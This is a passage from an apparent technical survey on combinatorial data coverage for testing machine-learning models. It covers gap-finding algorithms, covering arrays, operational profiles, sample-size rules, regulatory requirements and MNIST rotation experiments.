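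Asudeh and colleagues list only the most general gaps. They call any combination of values for some or all factors a pattern, and a pattern is uncovered if fewer items match it than the tester requires. An uncovered pattern is maximal if removing any one of its values gives a covered pattern. If the training set has enough huskies and enough snow but too few huskies with snow, "husky with snow" is maximal, and "husky with snow at night" does not need to be listed.

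If a pattern needs at least one example to count as covered, the animal table has six uncovered patterns, two pairs and four triples. Three of the triples contain an uncovered pair, so the list can be reduced to hair without live birth, ocean without live birth, and the remaining triple, which fits the adder.

The search relies on the fact that adding a condition to a pattern can never increase the number of items that match it. Once the search finds an uncovered pattern, it can skip every narrower version. If a pattern is covered, every broader version must be covered too.

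The researchers propose three algorithms that use this rule. PATTERN-BREAKER starts with the pattern that matches everything and adds one value at a time until too few items match. It is slow when most patterns are covered, because it must work through them all before it reaches the gaps. PATTERN-COMBINER starts with full descriptions and removes values. It gets the count for a broader pattern by adding the counts of narrower ones. For example, the number of hairy animals is the number of hairy ocean animals plus the number of hairy woodland animals. PATTERN-COMBINER is slow when most patterns are uncovered.

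DEEPDIVER adds values until it reaches an uncovered pattern, then removes values until it reaches a maximal one. In the animal table, it might start with all four animals, narrow them to those with hair (wolf and otter), then to those that also live in the ocean (otter), and then to those that are also without live birth (none). This last pattern is not maximal, because removing "ocean" leaves hair without live birth, which no animal matches either. Removing another value leaves either "hair" or "no live birth", and both have matches. The algorithm therefore records hair without live birth as a maximal uncovered pattern and skips every broader or narrower pattern.

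No algorithm can find every maximal gap quickly on every dataset, because the number of gaps can grow exponentially with the number of factors. With 1,000 listings from the rental site Airbnb, 13 attributes and a minimum of 50 examples per combination, Asudeh and colleagues found several thousand maximal gaps. Most specified five or six values. Only one specified a single value, and fewer than forty specified two. A tester could start with these, because they usually describe the largest groups of possible inputs.

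The researchers also looked for gaps in data on 6,889 people that ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, had published during an investigation of racial bias in criminal risk assessment. They described each person by sex (two values), age group (four), race (four) and marital status (seven), which gives 102 pairs of values. They counted a value or combination of values as covered if at least ten people had it. There were 65 maximal gaps, including 19 pairs. Since every individual value was covered, these 19 must be all the uncovered pairs, so 83 of the 102 pairs (81%) were covered. One gap was widowed Hispanic people. The data contained only two, and both had offended more than once.

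### Filling the gaps and checking whether they matter

One new item can fill several gaps, so filling each gap separately would waste effort. Asudeh and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly picks the description that fills the most remaining gaps. A hairy egg-laying animal in the ocean would fill both missing pairs in the animal table but doesn't exist, so the tester first has to give the algorithm rules that exclude impossible combinations. It would then choose two animals, such as an echidna in the woods and a fish in the ocean. For the ProPublica data, the algorithm produced five descriptions that together contained all the missing pairs the researchers considered valid. The data would still need enough people matching each pair to reach the minimum of ten.

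To find out whether such gaps affect predictions, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict from the four factors whether a person had reoffended. This classifier, which applies a sequence of yes-or-no questions, was right for 76% of a random test set. The researchers then set aside 20 of the 100 Hispanic women in the data as a separate test group and trained versions of the classifier with 0, 20, 40, 60 and all 80 of the rest. The version trained without any Hispanic women was right for fewer than half of the test group. Accuracy on that group improved as the researchers added Hispanic women to the training data, while overall accuracy stayed at 76%.

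The improvement slowed at around 40 women, which the researchers took as support for the rule of thumb of about 30. But the evidence for an exact threshold is weak because the test group had only 20 people. Each person changes the accuracy by five percentage points, and at 50% accuracy the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 points. The experiment is stronger evidence that a large gap can do serious damage without affecting the overall score.

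Other gaps of the same kind reduced accuracy by different amounts. The classifier was right for 39% of women in the "other races" category when its training data included none of them, and for 59% of men in that category when the men were left out instead. Asudeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the men behaving more like the people still in the training data. A coverage figure does not measure this similarity, because it counts every missing combination as equally new.

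Dividing quantities into bins also loses information about similarity. Look angles of 19.9° and 20.1° can fall into different bins, although the images are nearly identical. In *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues avoid this by treating a point as covered if the training set has enough points close to it.

### Learning better factors for predicting errors

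Cody and Freeman kept the bins but replaced the factors with features produced by metric learning, a family of methods that transform the data so that items of the same class lie close together and items of different classes lie further apart. They thought coverage might predict errors better if measured on these transformed features.

The researchers used six public datasets, on subjects from wine to breast cancer, and three metric-learning methods. They divided each transformed feature into five bins, along with any original feature that wasn't already discrete. They randomly split each dataset ten times into 80% training data and 20% test data, and trained three types of classifier on each split. They then separated the test items each classifier got right from those it got wrong, calculated SDCC between each group and the training data, and compared the two results. They reasoned that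 a larger difference meant coverage was better at predicting errors.

They repeated this for interactions of two, three and four factors, which gave 18 combinations of dataset and number of factors (t). In 10 of them, at least one metric-learning method produced a significantly larger difference than the original features. In five, the metric-learning methods and the original features did not differ significantly. In the other three, all on a dataset of rice grains, the original features did better.

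These results probably overstate how well metric learning would work in practice. The summary uses the best of the three methods for each combination, and a tester wouldn't know in advance which one that was. The methods also learned from all the data, including the test items and their correct answers. A tester predicting errors on new inputs doesn't have those answers yet.

The direction in which Cody and Freeman calculated SDCC causes a further problem. They measured the share of the training set's interactions that were missing from each group of test items, because this had correlated better with errors in earlier work. But a small group will lack more of the training set's interactions because it is small. On the rice data, a test set has 762 items, and a classifier with 92% accuracy gets about 701 right and 61 wrong. Each item has seven features, and therefore 35 four-way interactions.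 The 61 misclassified items can contain at most 2,135 different four-way interactions, while the 701 correctly classified ones can contain more than ten times as many. SDCC would therefore differ between the groups even if the errors were random.

Cody and Freeman found that the difference tended to grow with the classifier's accuracy. They interpret this as a sign that accurate classifiers can still be predictably wrong in certain regions, but one would also expect this pattern if group size played a part. Comparing the misclassified items with equally large random samples of correctly classified items would help to decide between these explanations. Group size alone can't explain why one set of features did better than another, because the groups were the same for each set. Its effect may be stronger, though, when the data are spread over more interactions.

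Even if learned features predict errors better, a tester can't use them to tell a photographer which images to take, because "feature 3 in bin 2 and feature 7 in bin 5" doesn't describe anything the photographer would recognize.

### Software for measuring coverage

Testers can use existing software for these calculations. NIST's *Downloadable tools* (2024), a page from the US standards agency, lists the Coverage of Data Explorer (CODEX) and a separate program that compares how often combinations appear in two datasets. According to the slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman, CODEX calculates CC for a dataset and SDCC for a split between training and test data. It can also identify items that would fill a gap, and build a set of a given size in which interactions appear as close to equally often as possible.

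CODEX can also plot a model's performance against coverage and break it down by interaction, which lets the tester check whether the model fails where coverage has gaps. This requires enough test items for each interaction. The satellite model from the previous section has 113 valid pairs, and each image contains ten, so a pair appears about 18 times on average in a test set of 200 images. Rare pairs appear much less often. If 9.1% of the images show snow, as in RarePlanes, that is only about 18 images, or four or five for each of the four landscapes if they are evenly spread.

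## Building a test set that covers the intended operating conditions

A tester who cannot inspect the training data for gaps has to build the test set from a description of the intended operating conditions. The tester can cover those conditions by including every relevant combination of factors at least once, or each combination about as often as it occurs in use.

The resulting test sets differ most in how they treat rare combinations. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 from use shows a husky in snow at night. A random sample of 200 photographs from use has an 82% chance of containing none. A test set of 200 that covers every combination contains at least one, but that is at least five times the rate in use.

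### Covering arrays

A covering array is a table with one row per test and one column per factor. Lanus and Freeman's definition requires that, for any t factors, every combination of their values appear in at least one row. The following array covers all pairs (t = 2) for a system that detects pedestrians.

| Test | Time | Weather | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | dry | standing |
| 2 | day | rain | walking |
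| 3 | night | dry | walking |
| 4 | night | rain | standing |

The three factors have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 full combinations and 12 pairs of values. Each test contains three pairs and no pair appears twice, so the four tests cover all 12. Three tests would not be enough, because time and weather alone have four combinations and each test can include only one of them. The four animals in the earlier table covered only 10 of their 12 pairs.

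The saving is much larger with more factors. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 full combinations, but six tests can cover all 180 pairs. In the first test, every factor is "no". In the other five, each factor is "yes" in a different set of three tests, and there are exactly ten ways to choose three tests out of five. Any two of these sets overlap, so every two factors are "yes" together at least once. The sets also differ, so each factor is "yes" at least once while the other is "no". The same method covers 126 factors with ten tests. Lanus and Freeman note that, for a fixed t and a fixed number of values, the number of tests grows only logarithmically with the number of factors.

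Even a large set of tests can miss many combinations of values if engineers don't design it to cover every pair of variables. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, describe 7,489 tests for spacecraft software with 82 variables. The tests included every combination of values for 82% of the 3,321 pairs of variables, so about 600 pairs lacked at least one combination. Two of the variables had six values each, so a covering array for this software needs at least 36 tests, and probably not many more.

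### Why one test per combination is too few

Kuhn and colleagues write that engineers can be confident that software works correctly for the combinations in tests it has passed. A learned model, however, can succeed on one image of a combination and fail on another. Two photographs of a pedestrian walking in the rain at night, for example, also differ in clothing, distance and much else that the tester has not listed.

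If a model fails on a share f of the inputs that fit a description, testing m of those inputs at random reveals at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. If the failure rate is 10%, one test has a 10% chance of finding the problem. The tester needs 29 tests for a 95% chance, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

Repeating each row of the pedestrian array 29 times would take 116 photographs. But every dry daytime photograph would show someone standing, so the tester could not find out whether the system misses people walking on dry days. Taking 15 photographs of each of the eight full combinations requires only four more photographs, and each pair then appears 30 times. A small covering array loses most of its advantage once each pair needs many tests. If there are too many factors to photograph every full combination, the tester can still vary the other factors each time a pair is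 repeated.

Stefani and colleagues count a cell of their collision-avoidance model as covered if it contains at least one data point, and consider coverage sufficient only when every remaining cell is covered. They also explain that this proves little about the system's behaviour. In the computer scientist Jeffrey Voas's model of software failure, a test reveals a fault only if the program executes the faulty part, this corrupts the program's internal state, and the corruption reaches the output. Stefani and colleagues compare covering a cell only to the first condition, executing the faulty part.

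A single failure is also hard to interpret. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, points out that one picture of a panda classified as a gibbon does not show that a classifier is defective, since its users may be satisfied with one mistake in 10,000. To judge whether it is defective, the tester needs to estimate how often it fails in use.

### Operational profiles

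In the early 1990s, John Musa, a software reliability engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, popularised the operational profile, a list of the things users do with a system and the probability of each. Testers draw tests according to those probabilities. If 90% of the calls through a telephone exchange are local, about 90% of the test calls should be local.

Wiesbrock gives an example of testing without such a profile. A developer promises a customer in Germany that a classifier will distinguish cats from dogs correctly 90% of the time. The classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two testers each choose 1,000 pictures, but with different proportions of cats and dogs.

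| | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Mix in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The first tester would tell the customer that the classifier performs as promised, and the second would say that it doesn't. Wiesbrock bases the true mix on the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, which is about 3 to 4. Either tester could calculate the true figure by weighting the results.

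Each group's weight is its share in use divided by its share in the test set. For the first tester, the weights are 0.4286 / 0.1 = 4.286 for dogs and 0.5714 / 0.9 = 0.635 for cats. The classifier got 85 dogs and 855 cats right, so the weighted accuracy is (85 × 4.286 + 855 × 0.635) / 1,000 = 0.907.

But weighting makes the estimate less precise. The first tester has only 100 dogs to represent 43% of use, so the standard error of the weighted accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points. With 429 dogs and 571 cats, it would be 0.9 points. The first tester's 1,000 labels therefore give about as much precision as 325 labels in those proportions.

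### Wiesbrock's probabilistically extended ontologies

A profile for two animals needs only two numbers, but a profile for 20 factors with four values each would need more than a trillion, one for each way of assigning a value to every factor. Wiesbrock wants to make such profiles manageable. His main example is a system that detects obstacles in front of a driverless train.

He starts with an ontology, a formal description of the things that can occur in a domain, their properties and their relations. His railway ontology includes tracks, signals, roads, stations, cars and weather. Its properties have classes such as "short" and "long", which together divide all possible situations into cells. A probabilistically extended ontology, or PEON, adds a probability for each cell. The modeller supplies marginal frequencies and dependencies, and an algorithm calculates the cell probabilities from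 them.

A marginal frequency is how often a value occurs regardless of everything else. These frequencies are often public. Each season has a probability of 0.25, and weather services know how often it rains heavily. Wind speeds in Germany follow a Weibull distribution, a standard statistical curve, so a computer can calculate the probability of "strong wind" from the speeds that define this class, and recalculate it if the modeller changes them.

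Dependencies describe how the factors are related. Some are logical rules, such as no snow in warm weather. Others are approximate relations, such as a curve for the usual temperature at each time of day, or the tendency of high-speed lines to have gentler bends. A noise setting determines how closely the profile follows an approximate relation.

The algorithm then searches for probabilities that fit all this information. Suppose it snows 10% of the time and is cold 40% of the time. If snow and temperature were independent, 6% of situations would have snow in warm weather. The rule against this combination sets its probability to zero, and the 10% and 40% totals determine the probabilities of the other three combinations.

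| | Cold | Warm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| No snow | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

A thousand tests drawn from this table would include about 100 with snow in cold weather, compared with 40 if the tester had treated the factors as independent. The calculation can also expose a mistake in the inputs. If the modeller had entered 8% for cold weather, no set of probabilities could satisfy both totals and the rule.

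In larger tables, many sets of probabilities can match the same totals. Wiesbrock chooses among them with optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another while minimizing a chosen quantity, here the distance from the stated relation. The algorithm keeps every marginal frequency as entered and places as much probability as it can close to the relation, such as the usual temperature curve. If the modeller adds noise, the algorithm moves some probability to neighbouring classes without changing the totals.

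The result is a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probabilities for each factor depend on the values already chosen for the factors that lead to it. To generate a test, a computer first picks the type of railway line, then three to seven track sections whose lengths and bends suit that type. It then picks signals, weather and traffic in the same way. Finally, it turns each class into a number. For example, if "fast" means 50 to 150 km/h, it might draw 87 km/h. Wiesbrock reports that the AI-LOK research project used a rudimentary PEON to produce such scenes, which simulators then rendered as trial tests for a railway object detector.

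A profile can match the marginal frequencies and still be wrong. Suppose half of all track sections belong to high-speed lines and half to urban lines, and half have gentle bends and half have tight ones. The probability of a high-speed section with a tight bend is zero if line type strictly determines the bend, and 25% if the two are independent. The true figure might be 10%, and all three profiles match the marginal frequencies. A tester who assumed the strict relation would never test a tight bend on a high-speed line. Wiesbrock suggests checking such relations against data, for instance by measuring correlations. His demonstration leaves out some dependencies, such as drivers slowing down as they approach a level crossing.

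The modeller must also decide how finely to divide the conditions. Wiesbrock's rule, which he calls the uniformity hypothesis, is to continue until the model is likely to fail at the same rate throughout each cell. The tester's choice of examples from a cell matters only if the failure rate varies within it, as with the winter huskies at the snow-free kennel. Wiesbrock concedes that such a systematic division is hardly possible in practice and recommends making the cells as fine as one can, although finer cells leave fewer tests in each.

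### Combining covering arrays with a profile

Wiesbrock objects to combinatorial testing because it ignores how often combinations occur. A tester who uses it to choose photos of cats and dogs will pick roughly equal numbers of long-snouted and short-snouted cats, which does not match the animals people photograph. He argues that the results are not valid for the intended conditions without further statistical information. He reports that even rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial selection in earlier experiments, although he describes at least one of the examples as simple.

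By contrast, NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* describes statistical and structural coverage metrics as "terribly inadequate" for many problems in assuring the safety of autonomous systems. It calls for methods that show whether tests cover the conditions such a system may meet. The disagreement is partly about whether a test should estimate accuracy in use or expose failures in rare conditions.

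Wiesbrock's objection applies to the unweighted score of a combinatorial test set. A tester who knows how often each combination occurs in use can treat each one as a stratum, a group of inputs sampled separately, and weight the results as in the cats and dogs example. Wiesbrock describes how to do this for existing test sets, including combinatorial ones. The tester assigns each test to a cell of the PEON, then compares each cell's share of the tests with the cell's probability in use.

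This works only if the test set includes every cell with more than a negligible probability. The four pedestrian tests leave four of the eight cells empty. If all eight are equally common, and the detector is right 99% of the time in the cells with tests and 60% in the others, its true accuracy is 79.5%. Repeating the four tests and weighting them would still give an estimate of 99%. The tester couldn't see this error in the results, because the detector performs equally well on every pair in the test set.

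A tester who wants an accuracy estimate therefore needs to fill the empty cells or assume that no three factors cause failures together. Alternatively, the tester can draw a random sample according to the profile and add tests for combinations the sample misses. The tester should then leave the added tests out of the accuracy estimate or give them suitable weights.

### Sample sizes and rules for ending a test

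Suppose a customer requires a failure rate below 0.1%, and the tester draws n independent tests at random from the conditions of use. A model with failure rate p passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a model exactly at the limit should have at most a 5% chance of passing:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2.

The tester therefore needs 2,995 tests without a failure. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the required number of tests is roughly 3 divided by the permitted failure rate. Wiesbrock mentions a system that detects people on the tracks with a sensitivity of 99.9999%. Confirming that sensitivity would take about three million tests with a person on the tracks and no failures. He recommends simulation to obtain this many.

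A test that permits no failures often rejects good models. A model with a failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. Permitting one failure raises the number of tests required to about 4,740. The tester has to choose how many failures to permit before testing starts. Someone who sees a failure in the first 2,995 tests and then keeps testing until the result looks acceptable has more than a 5% chance of approving a model that should fail.

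Wiesbrock gives a formula that also limits the risk of rejecting a good model. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and p the rate the developer expects, for instance half of p₀. Then

n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)².

Here α is the permitted risk of rejecting a model with rate p, β is the permitted risk of accepting one with rate p₀, and each z is a value from the normal distribution, which is 1.645 for a risk of 5%. With p₀ = 0.1%, p = 0.05% and both risks at 5%, the tester needs about 31,500 tests and approves the model if it fails no more than 22. That is more than ten times as many tests as before, but a model with half the permitted failure rate now has about a 95% chance of passing.

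Wiesbrock also offers a simpler rule based on a confidence interval. For a measured failure rate p̂ and an interval that extends d to either side, the tester needs at least (z/d)² × p̂ tests. The tester approves the model if p̂ is below p₀ − d. Halving d requires four times as many tests. The tester does not know p̂ beforehand, so choosing the number of tests requires a guess or a small trial.

All these numbers assume independent tests. A tester might extract 2,995 frames from 60 short video clips, but frames from the same clip show the same street, weather and pedestrians. If the model gets either every frame in a clip right or every frame wrong, the 2,995 frames provide no more evidence than 60 independent tests. Passing them all would show only that the failure rate is below about 4.9%.

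### Rare strata and wrong frequencies

A low overall failure rate can hide a high rate in rare conditions. Suppose snow makes up 1% of use. A random sample of 2,995 tests contains about 30 with snow, and a model that passes all 30 could still have a failure rate of up to 9.5% in snow, at 95% confidence. To show that the failure rate in snow is also below 0.1%, the model would have to pass 2,995 snow tests. Random sampling would take about 300,000 tests to collect that many, so the tester has to look for snow deliberately and then weight the results by how common each condition is in use.

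Requiring this evidence for every pair of conditions quickly becomes impractical. The satellite model described earlier has 16 pairs of landscape and season, and each image covers only one pair. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% for each pair would take at least 16 × 2,995 = 47,920 images, but RarePlanes has only 253 scenes. A 95% chance of noticing a 10% failure rate in each pair would take at least 16 × 29 = 464 images.

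An average failure rate is sometimes an unacceptable measure, however precise it is. Wiesbrock considers a train system that may miss at most one person in 100 million. Suppose it misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is roughly at the limit, but the system misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often as light-skinned people. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit must hold for each group separately. The tester then draws tests for each group from the conditions in which that group occurs.

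Assuming the wrong frequencies for operating conditions can also reverse the result of a test. Suppose a pedestrian detector fails on 0.02% of daytime images and 0.5% of night images, and the limit on its overall failure rate is 0.1%. If night makes up 10% of use, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.068%, and the detector passes. If night makes up 25%, the rate is 0.14% and it fails. More tests would measure the two failure rates more precisely but would not correct the assumed share of night use. A tester who is unsure of this share can report the value above which the detector fails, which is about 17% here.

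The cat and dog example has a similar problem, because the ratio of 3 to 4 compares animals, not photographs. People walk dogs in the street and keep many cats indoors, so a street camera would probably record more dogs than the ratio suggests. If dogs made up 80% of its pictures, the classifier's accuracy would be 87%, below the promised 90%.

### What regulators require of test data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training, validation and testing data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" (European Commission, *Article 10*, text as amended to 27 July 2026). The data must also be as complete and free of errors as possible, in view of the system's intended purpose. They must reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as the intended purpose requires. Developers must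 identify relevant gaps in the data. For high-risk systems that involve no training, these requirements apply only to the test data.

The article mentions both representativeness and completeness, but it does not set a minimum sample size or define "sufficiently". It allows a combination of datasets to meet the requirements, which seems to permit using a representative test set alongside one that concentrates on rare conditions.

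The independence requirement is less specific. An annotated edition of the same provision, *Article 10*, quotes the Act's definition of testing data as data for "an independent evaluation of the AI system" before its release. The definition does not expressly require the test data to come from a different source than the training data, so a random held-out split might satisfy it, although such a split can share all the gaps of the training set.

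Developers do not have to comply with these requirements yet. The EU had planned to apply them from August 2026, but Pala (2026) reports in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that the EU has delayed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

EASA, the aviation regulator, gives more detailed guidance in its concept paper on machine learning. The second issue, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Applicants should measure the trained model's performance on the test data, use the result in their safety assessment, and measure performance again after converting the model to run on its final hardware. They should also check that the model remains stable throughout its intended conditions when inputs vary slightly, for example because of sensor noise. Robustness tests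 should include rare and extreme cases (such as snow and fog), inputs from outside the intended conditions, and adversarial inputs.

Stefani and colleagues quote another passage of the guidance, which requires the test data to cover all the intended conditions "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". They note that the passage leaves open how applicants should demonstrate this. A report by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace proposed dividing the conditions into parts and checking that each part contains enough examples. In the report's case study, the researchers checked this by looking at a chart of two factors, the type of mission and the operating environment.

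EASA also warns that developers may need a new, independent test set if poor results lead them to change the data or the training. Suppose a detector fails on 40 test images of fog, and the developers add similar images to its training data until it passes. Its score on those 40 images then no longer measures how well it would handle new fog conditions. A tester with a limited budget should therefore set aside some labelled examples for a second test.

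EASA is still developing this guidance into formal rules. EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which extends it to more automated systems and to techniques such as reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, from September 2026, comments on that proposal closed in March and EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

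In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten non-binding guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that the data should represent the intended patients. Another is that the training and test sets should be independent, with patients, data acquisition and sites considered as possible sources of dependence. If one X-ray of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set, a model may do well on the test X-ray because it has learned from the other one.

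Lanus and Freeman report that one of the US Department of Defense's five ethical principles for AI requires systems to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested throughout their life cycle. The department also uses operational tests to determine whether a system is effective, suitable and survivable in its intended use. A defined use limits which conditions belong in the test set, but the tester still has to find out how often each occurs.

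## Building a challenging test set from gaps in the training data

A tester who can inspect the training data can find out which inputs are new to the model before running it. The tester lists every t-way interaction in the training set, then marks each candidate test input as covered if all its interactions are on the list and as uncovered otherwise. The tester then runs the model on both groups and reports a separate accuracy for each.

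Suppose the training set for the satellite model described earlier has no cloudy images with the sun above 60°. A candidate image shows grassland in summer under cloud, with the sun at 62° and a look angle of 15°. These five values form ten pairs, nine of which appear in the training set. The tenth, cloud with high sun, makes the image uncovered. The tester should also record the missing pair so that developers know which gap a failure belongs to.

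An image is uncovered if even one of its pairs is missing, so the uncovered group grows quickly with the number of factors. If each pair in an image has a 1% chance of being missing, independently of the others, about 10% of images with five factors are uncovered. With 20 factors, each image contains 190 pairs and about 85% of images are uncovered, so the group no longer singles out the difficult ones.

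To decide which uncovered inputs to test first, a tester could use a score that *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023) introduced for choosing training data. The score adds 1/t for each combination of t values in the input that is missing from the training data, with t running from one to six. Suppose the factors are animal, background and time of day. If the training data lacks one pair of values from a husky in snow at night, and therefore the full triple, the input scores 1/2 + 1/3, or 0.83. An input that lacks only the triple scores 0.33.

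Sorting can take a lot of work if the correct answer is one of the factors, as it is in the husky example. A photographer who goes out looking for huskies in snow knows the animal in advance, but a tester with a folder of unlabelled photographs has to label each one before sorting it.

### The experiment with rotated digits

Cody and colleagues tried the procedure on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They took 1,000 images of each digit and rotated them anticlockwise by 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 degrees, which gave 10,000 images at each angle. They trained a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier, on 9,000 upright images. It correctly classified 99% of another 1,000 upright images.

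The researchers described each image by four factors. The first was the digit, and the second, "circle", was whether the digit contains a closed loop, as 0, 6, 8 and 9 do. The third, density, was the average pixel value, divided into four bins. Rotation hardly changes any of these, so the researchers added a fourth factor that depends on it. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into 32 numbers and then reconstructs it, on upright digits. They then reduced each image's 32 numbers to two, plotted the results on a square and divided the square into 25 regions. The fourth factor was the region in which an image fell.

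Four factors give six pairs per image, but only the three pairs formed by digit, density and region affect the sorting, because the digit determines the value of "circle". For example, if no training image with a loop falls in some region, then no 6 does either, so the pair of 6 and that region is already missing.

The table shows the network's accuracy on covered and uncovered images. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of the network's errors that were on uncovered images.

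| Rotation | Covered images | Accuracy | Uncovered images | Accuracy | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9,839 | 0.96 | 161 | 0.81 | 7% |
| 30° | 9,625 | 0.76 | 375 | 0.51 | 7% |
| 45° | 8,317 | 0.49 | 1,683 | 0.18 | 25% |
| 60° | 7,874 | 0.31 | 2,126 | 0.10 | 26% |
| 75° | 7,543 | 0.24 | 2,547 | 0.09 | 29% |
| 90° | 6,848 | 0.21 | 3,152 | 0.09 | 35% |

(The counts at 75° add up to 10,090, so one of them probably contains a misprint.)

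The network did worse on uncovered images at every angle, by between 12 and 31 percentage points. These differences are too large to be due to chance. At 30°, for example, the difference is 25 points, while the standard error for the 375 uncovered images is about 2.6 points. From 60° onwards, the network did no better on uncovered images than random guessing among ten digits.

The combination of digit and region seems to account for most of the test set's difficulty. The region describes roughly what an image looks like, and the digit is its correct label. If a rotated 7 falls in a region where the training set has only 4s and 9s, the network may well classify it as a 4 or a 9, much as the husky classifier labels an image "wolf" when there is snow in it.

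Cody and colleagues checked whether the region alone was enough. Under a relaxed definition, an image counted as uncovered if its region contained any image that was uncovered under the original definition.

| Rotation | Covered images | Accuracy | Uncovered images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 7,127 | 0.96 | 2,873 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 5,415 | 0.80 | 4,585 | 0.69 |
| 45° | 3,172 | 0.55 | 6,828 | 0.39 |
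| 60° | 2,155 | 0.31 | 7,845 | 0.26 |
| 75° | 1,975 | 0.17 | 8,025 | 0.21 |
| 90° | 1,394 | 0.14 | 8,606 | 0.18 |

The differences are much smaller, and at 75° and 90° the network did slightly better on the uncovered images. A region holds 400 images on average, and a single odd image changes the classification of all the others. The relaxed group therefore contains many images with familiar combinations of values.

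### How much the gaps explain

A test set built only from gaps would miss most of the network's failures. When the test images are rotated by 30°, the 375 uncovered images account for about 184 of roughly 2,494 errors. The other 93% of errors occur on images classed as covered. Because the network trained only on upright images, "covered" here means only that an image is not new as measured by the four factors.

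Uncovered images still yield more failures than a random sample of the same size. At 30°, 200 uncovered images would contain about 98 failures, compared with about 50 in a random sample. The advantage is proportionally greater when the network does well overall. At 15°, the 161 uncovered images contain about 31 failures, while a random sample of that size would contain about seven. At 90°, where the network fails on most images, 200 uncovered images would contain 182 failures and 200 random ones 166.

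The paper's coverage figures are a weaker guide. The next table compares them with the network's accuracy on all images at each angle.

| Rotation | Accuracy | SDCC(rotated, upright) | SDCC(upright, rotated) | Images uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 2% |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 4% |
| 45° | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 17% |
| 60° | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 21% |
| 75° | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.25 | about 25% |
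| 90° | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 32% |

The share of rotated images that contain an interaction missing from the training set is easy to calculate, and it followed accuracy much better than SDCC(rotated, upright), the share of the rotated images' interactions that the training set lacks. SDCC stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. It doesn't measure how many images contain a missing interaction, so it was 0.07 at both 15° and 75°, although about 2% of images contained one at one angle and 25% at the other.

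The share of the training set's interactions that the rotated images lack (SDCC in the other direction) rose steadily as accuracy fell. Cody and colleagues cite this correlation to argue against researchers who doubt that coverage predicts errors. But the correlation comes from six rotations of the same images, and the angle itself, or anything else that increases with it, would correlate with accuracy just as well.

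The correlation also depends on the choice of factors. In initial experiments, it disappeared when the researchers left out the autoencoder region. They knew the images would differ by rotation, so they could add a factor that responds to it. A tester who doesn't know how the inputs will change once the model is in use could easily choose only factors like density and closed loops, and would then find no relation between coverage and errors.

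Uncovered images may also be hard for reasons unrelated to the training data. A 0 looks much the same after rotation, so it probably stays covered and easy to recognise, while a 4 or a 7 changes a lot. If the uncovered group contains fewer 0s, its accuracy will be lower even if the gaps have no effect. Comparing covered 7s with uncovered 7s would remove this particular bias. Finding out whether a missing interaction causes the errors requires training the model with and without that interaction in its training data, as in the systematic inclusion and exclusion experiments described earlier.

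Cody and colleagues compared two training sets. One network was trained on 9,000 images at 15°, and the other on 4,000 images at each of 0°, 15° and 30°. Both got 99% of held-out images at 15° right. They then tested both networks on 30,000 images at 30°, 45° and 60°.

| Training angles | Covered images | Accuracy | Uncovered images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 28,663 | 0.75 | 1,337 | 0.30 |
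| 0°, 15° and 30° | 29,768 | 0.85 | 232 | 0.23 |

Overall accuracy rose from about 73% to 85%, and the researchers conclude that training sets with better coverage produce more robust models. But filling the gaps seems to have contributed little to the improvement. The second network got about 3,460 more images right than the first. The first had already got about 400 of its 1,337 uncovered images right, so getting the rest right would have added only about 940. At least 2,500 of the additional correct answers must therefore be for images that the first training set already covered.

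The second training set also had the advantages of being a third larger and including 4,000 images at 30°, one of the three test angles. If those images came from the same 10,000 that the researchers used for testing at 30°, the second network had also been trained on some of the test images.

### New combinations in language

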